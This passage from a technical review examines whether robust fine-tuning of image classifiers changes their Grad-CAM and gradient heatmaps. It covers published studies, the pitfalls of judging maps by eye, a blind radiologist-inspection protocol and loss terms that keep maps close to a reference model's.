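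Gong and colleagues also measured input stability. They added faint Gaussian noise to the images and compared each model's Grad-CAM maps of the noisy and clean versions. As the noise grew from 1/255 to 9/255, the SSIM fell from 0.91 to 0.71 for the original CLIP, but only from 0.9999 to 0.986 for the fine-tuned version. SSIM can be high because large parts of both maps are blank, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. Since barely visible noise lowers the SSIM of the original model's maps to 0.91, an SSIM of 0.91 between the original and fine-tuned models' maps would not indicate a meaningful change.

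The improvement comes with a loss of accuracy, which Gong and colleagues measured on ViT-L/14. The table's average covers 13 datasets that they did not use for fine-tuning, and the attacks in the third column change each pixel by up to 4/255.

| Fine-tuning strength $\varepsilon$ | Average accuracy (%) | Average under attack (%) | ImageNet (%) | Satellite images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 72.95 | 0.00 | 74.90 | 62.65 |
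| 1/255 | 70.11 | 7.12 | 75.92 | 31.61 |
| 2/255 | 67.06 | 21.46 | 74.60 | 24.74 |
| 4/255 | 60.99 | 33.14 | 70.88 | 18.56 |

Even the weakest fine-tuning halved accuracy on satellite images, while accuracy on ImageNet, the source of the training images, rose by one percentage point. The paper recommends $\varepsilon=1/255$ as a compromise and shows that input-gradient maps already look much cleaner at that strength. However, it reports no pointing-game scores at that strength, and its main map scores come from a different network than the accuracy figures.

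In a small user study, 20 people saw an image with four Grad-CAM maps for different classes, without the class names, and picked the map they thought was for the correct class. For images that the model had classified correctly, 73% of the choices were right with the original CLIP and 74% with the fine-tuned one. For misclassified images, the share of correct choices rose from 40% to 65%, but those two percentages come from only five images per model. Participants also often chose the sparsest map, so the gain may be partly due to how the maps looked.

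In the published experiment closest to the hospital's case, Gong and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to GLoRIA, a chest X-ray model that pairs images with radiology reports and uses a ResNet-50. They show its input-gradient and Grad-CAM maps before and after fine-tuning for ten findings, including pneumonia and pneumothorax, and describe the new maps as much sparser and more focused on abnormal areas. They also say that convolutional networks such as this one benefit less than transformers. They provide pictures but no scores, so readers can't tell how often the highlighted region moved.

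### Blur and noise in a vision transformer

The hospital wants to fine-tune on grainy scans, and the main evidence on that kind of training comes from Gao and colleagues. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on blurred images, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs by about ten percentage points. The correct class was among the model's ten most probable classes for 90.3% of these photographs before fine-tuning and 95.4% afterwards. This second gain is smaller because the original model often already ranked the correct class highly, but not first.

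Applying the final classifier to the intermediate layers showed where in the network the improvement arises. On blurred images, the fine-tuned models reached the correct class in an earlier layer than the original did. Noisy images showed the same effect, but more weakly. The probability of the correct class rose above the original model's in the middle to late layers. Grad-CAM normally uses a late layer, so such changes could well affect its maps.

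Gao and colleagues' attention results are about how a model's attention changes when an image is damaged. They compared attention entropy between clean images and their damaged copies. Fine-tuning seemed to change this difference more for blur than for noise. With noise, the original model stood out only around layers 2 to 5.

It is unclear in which direction attention changes, because the paper interprets the differences inconsistently. It takes a negative difference in the early layers to mean that attention is more concentrated on the damaged image, but it interprets a large positive difference in later layers the same way. Only one of these interpretations can be right, so the paper's suggestion that fine-tuning on blur makes the model focus on more specific patches is doubtful.

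They also trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. For each patch, they measured the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and damaged images. The distribution of similarities was almost the same in the original model and in the one fine-tuned on the strongest blur. They conclude that fine-tuning didn't fundamentally change the representations.

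The result shows that the features became no more stable under blur after fine-tuning, which is surprising given the gain in accuracy. It does not show whether they are the same features as before, because each model had its own autoencoder and each comparison was between two images within one model. Two models could use quite different features and still have the same similarity between clean and blurred images.

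Gao and colleagues didn't compute Grad-CAM maps. They had the original model, the fine-tuned models and the same images for all of them, so they could have compared two models' attention on one clean image without further training. That would have tested whether the maps agree, at least for attention.

### Skin lesions and attack strength

In 2020, Margeloiu and colleagues examined several attribution methods on networks adversarially trained to classify skin lesions. They used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and 2,400 photographs with three diagnoses. They trained a new head for ten epochs and then the whole network for 25, once in the standard way and once for each of several attack strengths. The standard and robust networks were trained separately from the same pretrained model, so the standard network is a control for clean fine-tuning, not a reference model.

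The attack strength that gave the best maps depended on the attribution method. Input gradients looked most coherent at strengths 4 and 7. At strength 1.5, Grad-CAM highlighted only the lesion. At the other strengths it also gave considerable weight to the surrounding skin, and the researchers considered those maps generally uninformative. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the drop in the prediction, worked well at strength 4.5 but not at 3.5.

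They suggest that there may be an optimal attack strength, possibly different for each image, but chance is a simpler explanation. In a separate test, they trained networks that differed only in the order of the training images, and the input-gradient and Integrated Gradients maps still differed noticeably. If Grad-CAM varies in the same way, one network's maps would look best even if attack strength made no difference. Choosing the strength for each image by how clear the map looks would also favour attractive maps over faithful ones.

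The researchers judged all the maps by eye, on correctly classified images. They avoided the usual scores because those depend on perturbing the image, which makes less sense for networks trained to resist perturbations. Removal tests are hard to compare between an original model and a robust one for the same reason.

In their experiment, ordinary fine-tuning of a robust network's last layers made the input-gradient maps less noisy. They started from a network trained at strength 3 and froze its early layers. When they trained everything from the third block of convolutional layers onwards, accuracy was 3% higher than the robust network's but still below the standard network's. The maps still looked more coherent than the standard network's.

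This suggests that a hospital could adapt a robust model to its own scans without losing the cleaner input gradients. But fine-tuning used a thirtieth of the main training's initial learning rate, so the weights may have changed very little. The experiment also included no Grad-CAM maps, and fine-tuning the last layers changes the features and weights that Grad-CAM depends on.

### New heads on robust networks

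In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) used five ImageNet networks that others had already made robust, along with one standard network. They froze everything except a new linear layer, which they trained to detect bone fractures in X-rays. After they removed rotated and duplicate images from the test set, 69 X-rays with fractures remained, and orthopaedic surgeons marked the regions that matter for the diagnosis. The score is the share of the marked points that fall within the hottest 15% of the map, so a random map would score about 15%.

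| Network | Accuracy (%) | Under attack (%) | Points covered, input gradient (%) | Points covered, Integrated Gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2 | 87.0 | 62.7 | 57.4 |
| Swin | 97.6 | 82.2 | 59.1 | 53.3 |
| NIG | 97.6 | 79.5 | 48.0 | 45.7 |
| Revisiting | 99.0 | 78.9 | 60.9 | 52.4 |
| Light | 98.6 | 69.4 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| Standard | 93.5 | 0.0 | 25.8 | 10.6 |

The robust networks' maps covered many more of the surgeons' points than the standard network's. The standard network's Integrated Gradients maps did worse than random ones. More robust networks also tended to have maps that covered more points, with a Spearman correlation between robustness and coverage of 0.83 for input gradients and 0.94 for Integrated Gradients.

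Najafi and colleagues conclude that robustness makes explanations agree better with clinical judgement. However, the networks they compared also have different architectures and come from different research groups, and the standard network was the least accurate on intact X-rays. A better backbone could produce both higher accuracy and better maps. Isolating the effect of robustness would require comparing standard and robust versions of the same architecture.

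The study measures the quality of maps from methods other than Grad-CAM. It couldn't have measured how well maps from before and after fine-tuning agree, because the networks had a thousand ImageNet classes and none for fractures until they were given new heads. There is therefore no earlier fracture map to compare with. The same problem arises whenever fine-tuning introduces a new task.

### Related comparisons

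Studies have separately used each part of the missing test, which would compare maps from before and after robust fine-tuning on the same images. Elangovan and Ting compared old and new maps on the same X-rays, but after ordinary fine-tuning. Piland and colleagues did so after training that deliberately distorted the maps. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) uses SSIM and squared distance to compare Grad-CAM maps of clean and attacked images, rather than maps from two models.

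Two studies from 2026 compare standard CLIP with an adversarially trained version. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026), which uses both models to study how images relate to brain activity, describes the two models' attribution maps as spatially distinct. In some examples, the standard model's maps gave weight to the background, but the researchers found no clear statistical evidence that the models generally differed in this way. They also caution that the background may be relevant, since people use context too.

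*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) describes the robust model's class activation maps as smoother and less concentrated, while Gong and colleagues describe theirs as sparser. These descriptions needn't conflict, since the models, images and methods differ and both descriptions rest mainly on pictures, but they show that robust fine-tuning does not always change the maps in the same way. When the researchers put written words into the images, the highlighted area moved from the object to the text, and the robust model was still susceptible to this. If the hospital's model relies on the text label in the corner of its scans, robust fine-tuning may not stop it from doing so.

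*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), an earlier paper that shares three authors with Gong et al., found almost no gain in quality when it compared attribution maps of bird photographs with records of where people looked. The top 5% of both overlapped by 33.4% without adversarial training, by 32.9% to 34.2% at moderate strengths, and by 31.8% at the highest. Maps can thus become cleaner without agreeing better with human gaze.

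The missing comparison would need little new software. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit with 27 robustness methods, trained models and a library for Grad-CAM and its variants. The paper uses it to show attention maps of a normal and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 side by side. New code would have to score such pairs over a test set. To answer the hospital's question, the robust network would also have to start from the normal network's weights.

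The table lists the main findings. None of them is a direct measurement of map agreement.

| Model | Training | Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot (Gong and colleagues) | Adversarial fine-tuning | Grad-CAM | Map quality | Pointing game 51.0% → 74.0% |
| CLIP, zero-shot (Gong and colleagues) | Adversarial fine-tuning | Input gradient | Map quality | Pointing game 25.8% → 71.2% |
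| CLIP, linear classifier (Gong and colleagues) | Adversarial fine-tuning, then a new head | Grad-CAM | Map quality | Pointing game 33.3% → 33.6% |
| CLIP (Gong and colleagues) | Adversarial fine-tuning | Grad-CAM | Input stability | SSIM under the strongest noise 0.71 → 0.99 |
| Vision transformer (Gao and colleagues) | Corruption fine-tuning | Attention entropy | Input stability | Clear change for blur, little for noise |
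| Vision transformer (Gao and colleagues) | Corruption fine-tuning | Sparse-autoencoder features | Input stability | Almost no change for blur |
| ResNet-18, skin lesions (Margeloiu and colleagues) | Adversarial, from ImageNet weights | Grad-CAM | Map quality, by eye | Confined to the lesion at one strength only |
| Robust ResNet-18, skin lesions (Margeloiu and colleagues) | Ordinary fine-tuning of later layers | Input gradient | Map quality, by eye | Less noise |
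| Six networks, fractures (Najafi and colleagues) | New head on a frozen network | Input gradient | Map quality | 40–63% of marked points covered in robust networks, 26% in the standard one |

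## What the eye can and cannot tell from heatmaps

Researchers who train robust networks usually present heatmaps in a panel, with a few images in rows, the models in columns, and a paragraph on how the columns differ. The weakness of a panel is how its images were chosen. Suppose a new model's maps look better than the old one's in 10% of 10,000 test images and no better in the rest. Someone looking for illustrations could pick from 1,000 images that favor the new model, but the chance that four randomly drawn images would all favor it is only about 1 in 10,000.

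### Two recent panels

In *CARD*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" networks to imitate a large robust "teacher". They start with a student produced by an existing method, use it to improve the teacher, and then train the student further. This last step is a kind of adversarial fine-tuning, with the earlier student as the reference model. Their panel shows Grad-CAM maps for attacked images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with several students in the middle columns and the teacher on the right. They conclude that their student focuses more consistently on the object and that its maps look more like the teacher's.

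That is a claim about map agreement, but Li and colleagues give no similarity score and no rule for choosing the images. The students also differ little in performance. Under the strongest attack, the extra training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 27.80% to 28.19%, a net gain of 39 images in 10,000. The maps may still have changed a lot, but a reader looking at a panel of heatmaps can't distinguish such a change from one that a new random seed would cause.

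The panel has a single column of attacked images for all the networks, and it matters which network the attack targeted. One student network classified 33% of images correctly when the attack targeted it and 40% when a similar attack targeted a separate robust ResNet-18. A tidier map could therefore just mean that the attack was less effective against that network.

Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *ANROT-HELANet*, built a robust network for few-shot classification, where a model has to recognise new classes from one or five examples each. They say they chose images of a sail, a fishing reel, a dome and a piano because the important regions lie in different parts of the picture and a shift is easy to see. This choice is sensible for illustrating a shift, but it can't show how common shifts are. The panel shows only the robust network, so it concerns input stability and can't show what robust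 training did to the maps.

Lee and colleagues judged by eye how far the hot region moved as they increased the strength of the attack, and related the shifts to accuracy.

| Attack strength | Accuracy (%) | Their description of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.1 | In place |
| 0.10 | 78.0 | In place |
| 0.15 | 73.9 | In place |
| 0.20 | 70.3 | Some shift for the sail, dome and piano |
| 0.25 | 68.6 | Conspicuous shift for all four |

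Under the attack, accuracy fell by 14 points while the maps seemed unchanged, and by only 5 more as they visibly shifted. With random noise, the maps clearly shifted from a strength of 0.15, where accuracy was still 88.0%. The maps and accuracy therefore didn't change together, although the researchers use the shift to explain the later drop in accuracy. In their next section, they cite the same attack panel as evidence that strengths of 0.05 to 0.10 can already move attention away from key features. They had no fixed criterion for what counts as a shift, and they read the same figure in two opposite ways.

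Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, measured such differences between two versions of a vision transformer, one first trained to classify birds and the other to caption them. They fine-tuned both for classification with the same settings, then scored the maps on five measures, using two attribution methods and several seeds. The captioning version's maps put more heat on annotated parts of the bird and less on the background, although the model was no more accurate. The five measures assess map quality, but the same design would work for robust fine-tuning.

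### How drawing changes the impression

Enlarging a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map to 224 by 224 pixels puts the cell centres 32 pixels apart. With bilinear interpolation, a single cell of value 1 surrounded by zeros becomes a hill. At a horizontal distance $d_x$ and a vertical distance $d_y$ from the centre of the cell, both at most 32 pixels, its height is:

$$\Big(1-\frac{|d_x|}{32}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{|d_y|}{32}\Big)$$

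The hill is 64 pixels wide whether the network responded to a small text label or a large lesion. Forty-nine random numbers, enlarged the same way, would also produce soft hills and valleys. The smooth look of a Grad-CAM map comes from the enlargement and is not evidence that the model has found an object. Drawing the 49 cells as plain squares next to the smooth version shows the map's real resolution.

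Dividing each heatmap by its own maximum hides how strong the evidence is. If the signed map of one scan peaks at 12 and that of another at 0.3, both heatmaps show a bright red spot, and a radiologist could take the second for a confident finding. Drawing two models' maps on one raw scale can also mislead, because the raw size of a map depends partly on the overall scale of the model's weights. A compromise is to divide all of a model's maps by the same number, such as the 99th percentile of its cell values over the test set. Weak maps then look weak, and the model's overall scale cancels out.

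The colour scale adds its own distortion. In the common rainbow scale "jet", a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 turns a cell from turquoise to yellow, which looks dramatic. A rise from 0 to 0.12 only turns dark blue into a brighter blue, so it is easy to miss, even though it might mean the model is starting to rely on the text label. Programs also usually blend the colours with the photograph, so the same value looks different on white bone and on a black background. A scale that runs evenly from dark to light in a single hue avoids sudden jumps.

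In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed people Grad-CAM maps drawn as black-and-white masks, contour lines or heatmaps, and asked whether each map was well aligned with an object in the image. The drawing style significantly affected the answers. People were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little, and more likely to approve of maps whose values were nearly all either high or low. If robust fine-tuning made Grad-CAM's hot region spread beyond the object, viewers might therefore rate the new maps as better even if they were less faithful.

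Large central objects make the problem worse, because any map with a blob in the middle looks right. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a detector of AI-generated product photographs, using as one control a centred blob that does not depend on the detector. On 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region, the blob located the edit about as well as the best of the real maps. The paper's opening figure gives a different impression, because it shows a photograph where the real map hits the edited object and the blob misses it.

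Kuturin and colleagues then deleted the highlighted regions to see whether the detector's score moved more than it did with a random map. Twelve of 17 maps passed on edited images and eight on fully generated ones. The blob failed on both, and no variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage. They caution that failing their test doesn't prove that a map is uninformative. Traces of AI generation are also spread over the whole picture, so Grad-CAM may do better with classifiers that recognise objects. Still, a column of centred blobs is an easy control to add to a panel of heatmaps. If the blobs look as convincing as the model's maps, the images are too easy to be a useful test.

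### What 65 students preferred

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), which compares natural, adversarial and smoothed training on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, also includes a study in which 65 graduate students judged the maps. All had at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw input-gradient maps from all three models for ten random Fashion-MNIST images and ten random CIFAR-10 images, in random order and without being told which model was which.

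For each of the 60 maps, the students rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the model's classification based on the explanation. Finally, they saw the three models' maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible one. The last two rows of the table give the models' accuracy on clean test images.

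| | Natural | Adversarial | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students clearly preferred the maps of the robust models and put less trust in the natural models, even though the natural models made about half as many errors on clean images as the other two. The students couldn't know the error rates, and their ratings of trust in a classification can't replace that information. Even the best maps averaged only 3.14, just above the neutral midpoint.

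The trust ratings also rose much more than the evidence of faithfulness. They were more than a point higher on a five-point scale with smoothed training than with natural training, while the ROAD scores of the same kind of map were only 0.01 higher on Fashion-MNIST and 0.04 higher on CIFAR-10. The two scales have different units, so the comparison is rough.

The students' written comments suggest that they judged how the maps looked and how well they fit the picture. They called the natural maps "too noisy" and the adversarial ones "sharper but incomplete", and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better. Neither rating question could test whether a map accurately reflected the model. Hiding the models' names has a limited effect, because a noisy map is easy to recognise after a few trials.

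If 65 people rated 60 maps each, there should be 3,900 ratings, but the F-statistics and p-values that Bhusal and colleagues published match an analysis of 840. They also report a p-value of about $3\times10^{-11}$ for the difference in trust between the adversarial and smoothed models, which is hard to reconcile with means only 0.06 apart and standard deviations of about 1. The preference for robust over natural maps is large enough to be credible despite these discrepancies, but the claim that smoothing increased trust is doubtful. Bhusal and colleagues don't report how much the students agreed with one another, and 20 images are a small sample however many people rate them.

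The study also leaves open how people would judge Grad-CAM maps. The students mainly complained that the natural model's maps were noisy, and Grad-CAM's enlarged grid hides fine noise in every model.

### Can people spot a faulty model?

A better test of a heatmap is whether people can use it to predict what the model will do. *Sparks of Explainability* describes experiments in which participants saw a few images with the model's prediction and an explanation, then predicted its output on new images without help. In one scenario, which used a biased classifier of huskies, participants shown uninformative explanations predicted the classifier's decisions less well than with no explanation. So if robust fine-tuning made the hospital's maps misleading, continuing to show them could be worse than showing none.

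*Explaning with trees* (2024) tested separately whether people viewing heatmaps noticed that a model was relying on the wrong thing and whether they could name the cause. The study trained three cat-and-dog classifiers on deliberately biased pictures. In one training set every cat sat on a cushion, and in another every cat appeared with a person. Participants saw maps of five images that the biased model had classified correctly, so the predictions did not reveal the bias. The difference between noticing a problem and naming its cause matters for the hospital, because a radiologist may sense that a map is odd without realising that the model has started to use the text label.

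People also tend to see what they expect in a map. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) guards against this by hiding the name of the object the map is supposed to explain. Each of its 200 participants looked at 31 images containing at least two kinds of objects and had to work out which one the map was for. One very clear map served as an attention check, which 98% of participants passed.

Participants in these experiments never saw the same model's maps from before and after fine-tuning. The experiments can help in designing such a test, but not in predicting how well radiologists would do in it.

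### What a single score averages away

People inspecting heatmaps by eye notice patterns that nobody thought to measure, which is an advantage over a similarity score. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the correlation between old and new maps is 0.80 on 970 of 1,000 scans. On the other 30, the new map also highlights the text label in the corner, and the correlation is only 0.50. The average is 0.791, which looks negligibly different from 0.80. A radiologist who saw those 30 maps in a row would notice the highlighted label at once.

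The same goes for heat along the image border, grid-like artefacts, and a marker that researchers have planted. People can also see when a score is high for a bad reason, such as both maps being blank.

The right images are hard to find. A random sample of 20 scans would contain at least one of the 30 affected scans only 46% of the time, and a single odd map is easy to dismiss. Sorting the scans by map agreement would group all 30 at the low end. The agreement score is therefore useful for choosing which maps to inspect, and visual inspection is useful for working out what has happened. Testing whether the model relies on the label then requires an intervention, such as covering the label and running the model again.

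### A protocol for blind inspection

The weaknesses of these panels and studies suggest the following design for the hospital:

1. Write down the question before anyone sees a map, for example: "Do these two maps highlight the same part of the chest?" The answer is yes or no, with room for a comment. Which map looks better is a separate question and belongs in a separate session.
2. Compute map agreement for all test scans. Let a program draw 20 scans at random from the tenth with the lowest agreement and 60 from the rest.
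3. Draw all maps with the same colour scale, one scaling constant per model, and the unmarked scan beside them.
4. Show the reference model's map and the fine-tuned model's map side by side, in random order, without naming the models or the diagnosis.
5. Mix in control pairs from two reference models that differ only in their random seed, along with a few pairs of identical maps as an attention check.
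6. Have at least two radiologists answer independently, and report how far they agree.

The hospital has to choose the control scans by the same rule, applied to the agreement between the two seeds' maps. If it reused the scans on which the fine-tuned model's maps had changed most, the two seeds' maps would look more alike than they should.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radiologist sees a difference in 14 of the 20 low-agreement pairs and in 6 of the other 60. Pooling them gives 20 of 80, or 25%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents low-agreement scans. Weighting each group by its share of the test set gives $0.1\times0.70+0.9\times0.10$, or 16%. If the same calculation gives 14% for the seed pairs, the radiologist sees hardly more change after fine-tuning than after retraining. With 80 pairs, the 16% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, so the inspection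 could easily miss a moderate effect.

Agreement between the raters needs a correction for chance. Suppose a second radiologist also marks 20 of the 80 pairs as different, and the two give the same answer for 64 pairs, or 80%. Two people who each marked a quarter of the pairs at random would already agree on 62.5% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they cover, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

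$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.625}{1-0.625}\approx0.47$$

The radiologists agree that 12 pairs look different, and each marks another 8 that the other does not. It would be useful for them to review those 16 disputed pairs together after both have submitted their answers, because their comments may show that one was judging where the heat lies and the other how far it spreads.

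## Fine-tuning with a term that keeps the maps in place

If the hospital finds that robust fine-tuning changed its heatmaps too much, it can train again with a loss that penalises the change:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(\theta)+\lambda\;d\big(M_\theta(x),\,M_0(x)\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}$ is the robustness loss, $M_\theta(x)$ is the map of the model in training, $M_0(x)$ is the reference model's map, and $d$ is a distance between maps. If the weight $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary robust fine-tuning. If $\lambda$ is very large, the model may stay so close to the reference model that it never becomes robust.

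One training step with Grad-CAM looks like this:

1. Make a noisy or attacked copy of the scan and compute the robustness loss on it.
2. Run the clean scan through the reference model, whose weights stay fixed, and compute its map for the correct class.
3. Run the same scan, cropped and flipped the same way, through the new model and compute its map for the same class.
4. Rescale both maps, compute their distance, multiply it by $\lambda$ and add it to the robustness loss.
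5. Differentiate the total with respect to the new model's weights, and update them.

The two models are identical when fine-tuning starts, so a squared distance and its gradient are both zero. The term affects training only after the robustness loss has changed the weights.

Step 5 needs second derivatives because the map already contains derivatives. For the signed map $S=\sum_k\alpha_kA^k$, the product rule gives:

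$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta}=\sum_k\Big(\frac{\partial\alpha_k}{\partial\theta}A^k+\alpha_k\frac{\partial A^k}{\partial\theta}\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial\alpha_k}{\partial\theta}=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

To compute the last expression, the program has to keep the calculation of the first gradient in memory and differentiate through it. The extra computation depends on the number of layers between the feature maps and the logit. With average pooling and a linear head, $\alpha_k$ is the head's weight divided by $Z$, so the second derivative is trivial. VGG requires more computation because it has several fully connected layers there. A term that matches input-gradient maps has to differentiate through the backward pass of the entire network.

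In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the time and memory needed to train a vision transformer for one epoch on ImageNet with a single graphics processor. Ordinary training took 2.6 hours and 33.7 GB of memory. CGC, which uses second-order gradients to make a model's maps consistent, took 5.4 hours and 64.2 GB.

Grad-CAM's ReLU passes no gradient through cells whose signed value is negative, so if the new model's map has gone completely blank, the term can't restore it. Matching the signed maps from before the ReLU avoids this.

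### Agreement terms and stability terms

A stability term looks similar, but it compares two maps of the new model, $d(M_\theta(x),M_\theta(x+\delta))$, and doesn't use the reference model. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, point out that a model can minimise such a term by producing the same map for every image. If the hospital's new model gave every scan the same heatmap, highlighting the middle of the chest, the term would be zero but the heatmaps would be useless.

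Conversely, an agreement term that uses only clean scans doesn't stop the map from shifting when grain appears. Some methods therefore compare the new model's map of the perturbed image with the reference model's map of the clean one, $d(M_\theta(x+\delta),M_0(x))$. If this difference were zero for every allowed perturbation, including $\delta=0$, the new model's map would match the reference map on the clean image and stay the same under perturbation. But fine-tuning reduces the difference only for the perturbations used in training, which may not include $\delta=0$.

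### Compressed networks

Park and colleagues made early use of an agreement term in 2020, in work on compression rather than robustness. They wanted to repair the damage that compression does to attribution maps. They compressed a VGG16 trained on PASCAL VOC 2012, using pruning, which removes weights or whole channels, and distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a large one's outputs. While training the compressed network, they added to the loss the distance between its Grad-CAM map and the original network's at the last convolutional layer, after dividing each map by its length.

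They matched only the map of the original network's top class, because each additional class needs its own backward pass. They also tried a term that takes less computation, which matches the sum of the squared activations over all channels. This term doesn't depend on the class and needs no second derivatives. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the Grad-CAM maps of the compressed and original networks.

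| Compressed network | No term | Activation term | Grad-CAM term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, half the channels | 0.705 | 0.788 | 0.873 |
| Distilled, an eighth of the channels | 0.563 | 0.652 | 0.813 |
| Pruned, 97% of weights removed | 0.790 | 0.895 | 0.913 |

The activation term, which takes little compute, achieved 85% of the Grad-CAM term's gain in the pruned network but half or less in the distilled ones. The distilled networks started from random weights, while the pruned one kept some of the original network's weights. Robust fine-tuning also starts from the original's weights, so the activation term might be enough there, though these experiments didn't test that.

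The Grad-CAM term didn't reduce predictive performance. In the smallest distilled network, mean average precision rose from 76.9% to 80.1%. This gain complicates the comparison a little. Park and colleagues scored each network only on the images it classified correctly, so a more accurate network is scored on more images.

The benefit was also much smaller on ImageNet. A network with 60% of its weights pruned had a similarity of 0.975 without the term and 0.980 with it. Park and colleagues suspect that maps are easy to preserve on ImageNet because most pictures have one object in the centre. For the same reason, maps of unrelated ImageNet pictures may also have a high cosine similarity, in which case 0.975 would be weaker evidence of preservation than it seems.

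### Grad-CAM terms in adversarial fine-tuning

Hahnemann and colleagues made the direct comparison that the searches of preprints didn't find. In a working paper of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they fine-tuned classifiers for robustness and measured the distance between the Grad-CAM maps before and after fine-tuning on the same clean images. They used ResNet20, a small network, on CIFAR-10, and started from three original models, each with an accuracy of at least 91.6%.

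The experiments covered three standard kinds of adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART), each with and without added map terms. For comparison, they included RAR and CRC, which have only a stability term. The table gives ranges for RAR and the three extended methods because each was trained against six kinds of attack, which target the prediction, the map or both. The distance is the mean squared difference per pixel between maps whose values run from 0 to 1.

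| Training | Map terms | Clean accuracy (%) | Distance from original maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | None | 76.1 | 0.044 |
| TRADES | None | 79.8 | 0.036 |
| MART | None | 74.6 | 0.047 |
| Extended PGD-AT | Attacked image with original's clean map | 69.6–77.8 | 0.037–0.125 |
| Extended TRADES | Clean map with original's; clean with attacked | 78.3–88.1 | 0.035–0.045 |
| Extended MART | Attacked image with original's clean map; clean with attacked | 70.2–83.6 | 0.037–0.095 |
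| RAR | Clean with attacked | 69.6–87.1 | 0.038–0.120 |
| CRC | Clean with randomly perturbed | 77.2 | 0.108 |

The changes from ordinary adversarial training seem larger than "minimal", as Hahnemann and colleagues describe them. A mean squared difference of 0.036 to 0.047 corresponds to a typical difference of about a fifth of the scale at each pixel. In a set of example maps that they compare with a fixed target map, an error of 0.04 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.83. So the maps stayed similar but changed visibly. There is no baseline for retraining with a new seed, so it isn't clear whether that would have changed them less.

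Some of the distance may also come from changed predictions, because the average covers all test images and the formula doesn't fix the class. If each map explains the model's own prediction, the distance compares maps for two different classes on many of the images that only the original model classified correctly.

The agreement term in extended TRADES penalises the distance in the last column, yet in five of the six extended versions that distance was larger than with plain TRADES. This comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect, because the extended versions also used larger batches and mostly different attacks. In the sixth version, which used the ordinary attack, the distance was slightly smaller (0.035 instead of 0.036), but Hahnemann and colleagues had chosen that version's settings for accuracy alone.

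The term seems to have prevented the worst outcomes. Extended TRADES, the only method that directly compares the two models' clean maps, stayed at or below 0.045 against every kind of attack. RAR and extended PGD-AT, which don't make this comparison, exceeded 0.09 in two of their six versions. But the search for good settings had failed for those two versions, so poor training may be part of the reason.

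Ordinary adversarial training was enough to keep the maps stable. Attacks that left the prediction unchanged and aimed only at the map moved it by at most 0.023, and none succeeded in imposing a chosen target map. The extended versions were mostly no better at this and took about six times as long per epoch (607 seconds, compared with 91 for PGD-AT), mainly because their training attacks take longer to compute. Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that training against attacks on the maps currently brings little or no benefit, and say the reason remains unclear.

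### Two methods that train for stability

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add several map terms to adversarial training but don't use a reference model. One term penalises the distance between the Grad-CAM maps of a clean image and its attacked copy. Another pulls the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, on the theory that contrast tends to follow objects. They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight image collections, four of them from wildlife cameras.

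The guide would be a poor choice for the hospital. On a chest X-ray, the greyscale copy is the scan itself, so the loss would reward heat on bright bone and discourage it on the dark lungs. A white text label in the corner would be among the regions the loss rewards most.

Accuracy under attack improved in Chen and colleagues' experiments. On one camera's images, for example, it rose from 3.6% with standard training to 42.4%. It was 42.8% without the greyscale term, so that term didn't cause the gain. No version omits only the Grad-CAM stability term, so its contribution is unknown.

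The evidence on map quality is mixed. On the same camera's images, removing the highlighted region lowered the probability of the correct class by 58 percentage points, compared with 43 for standard training, which suggests better maps. But keeping only the highlighted region lowered it by 52 points, compared with 15, which suggests worse maps. Chen and colleagues report a 16% increase in training time per epoch. That increase is probably not relative to plain training, since the ten attack steps per image alone should add far more than that.

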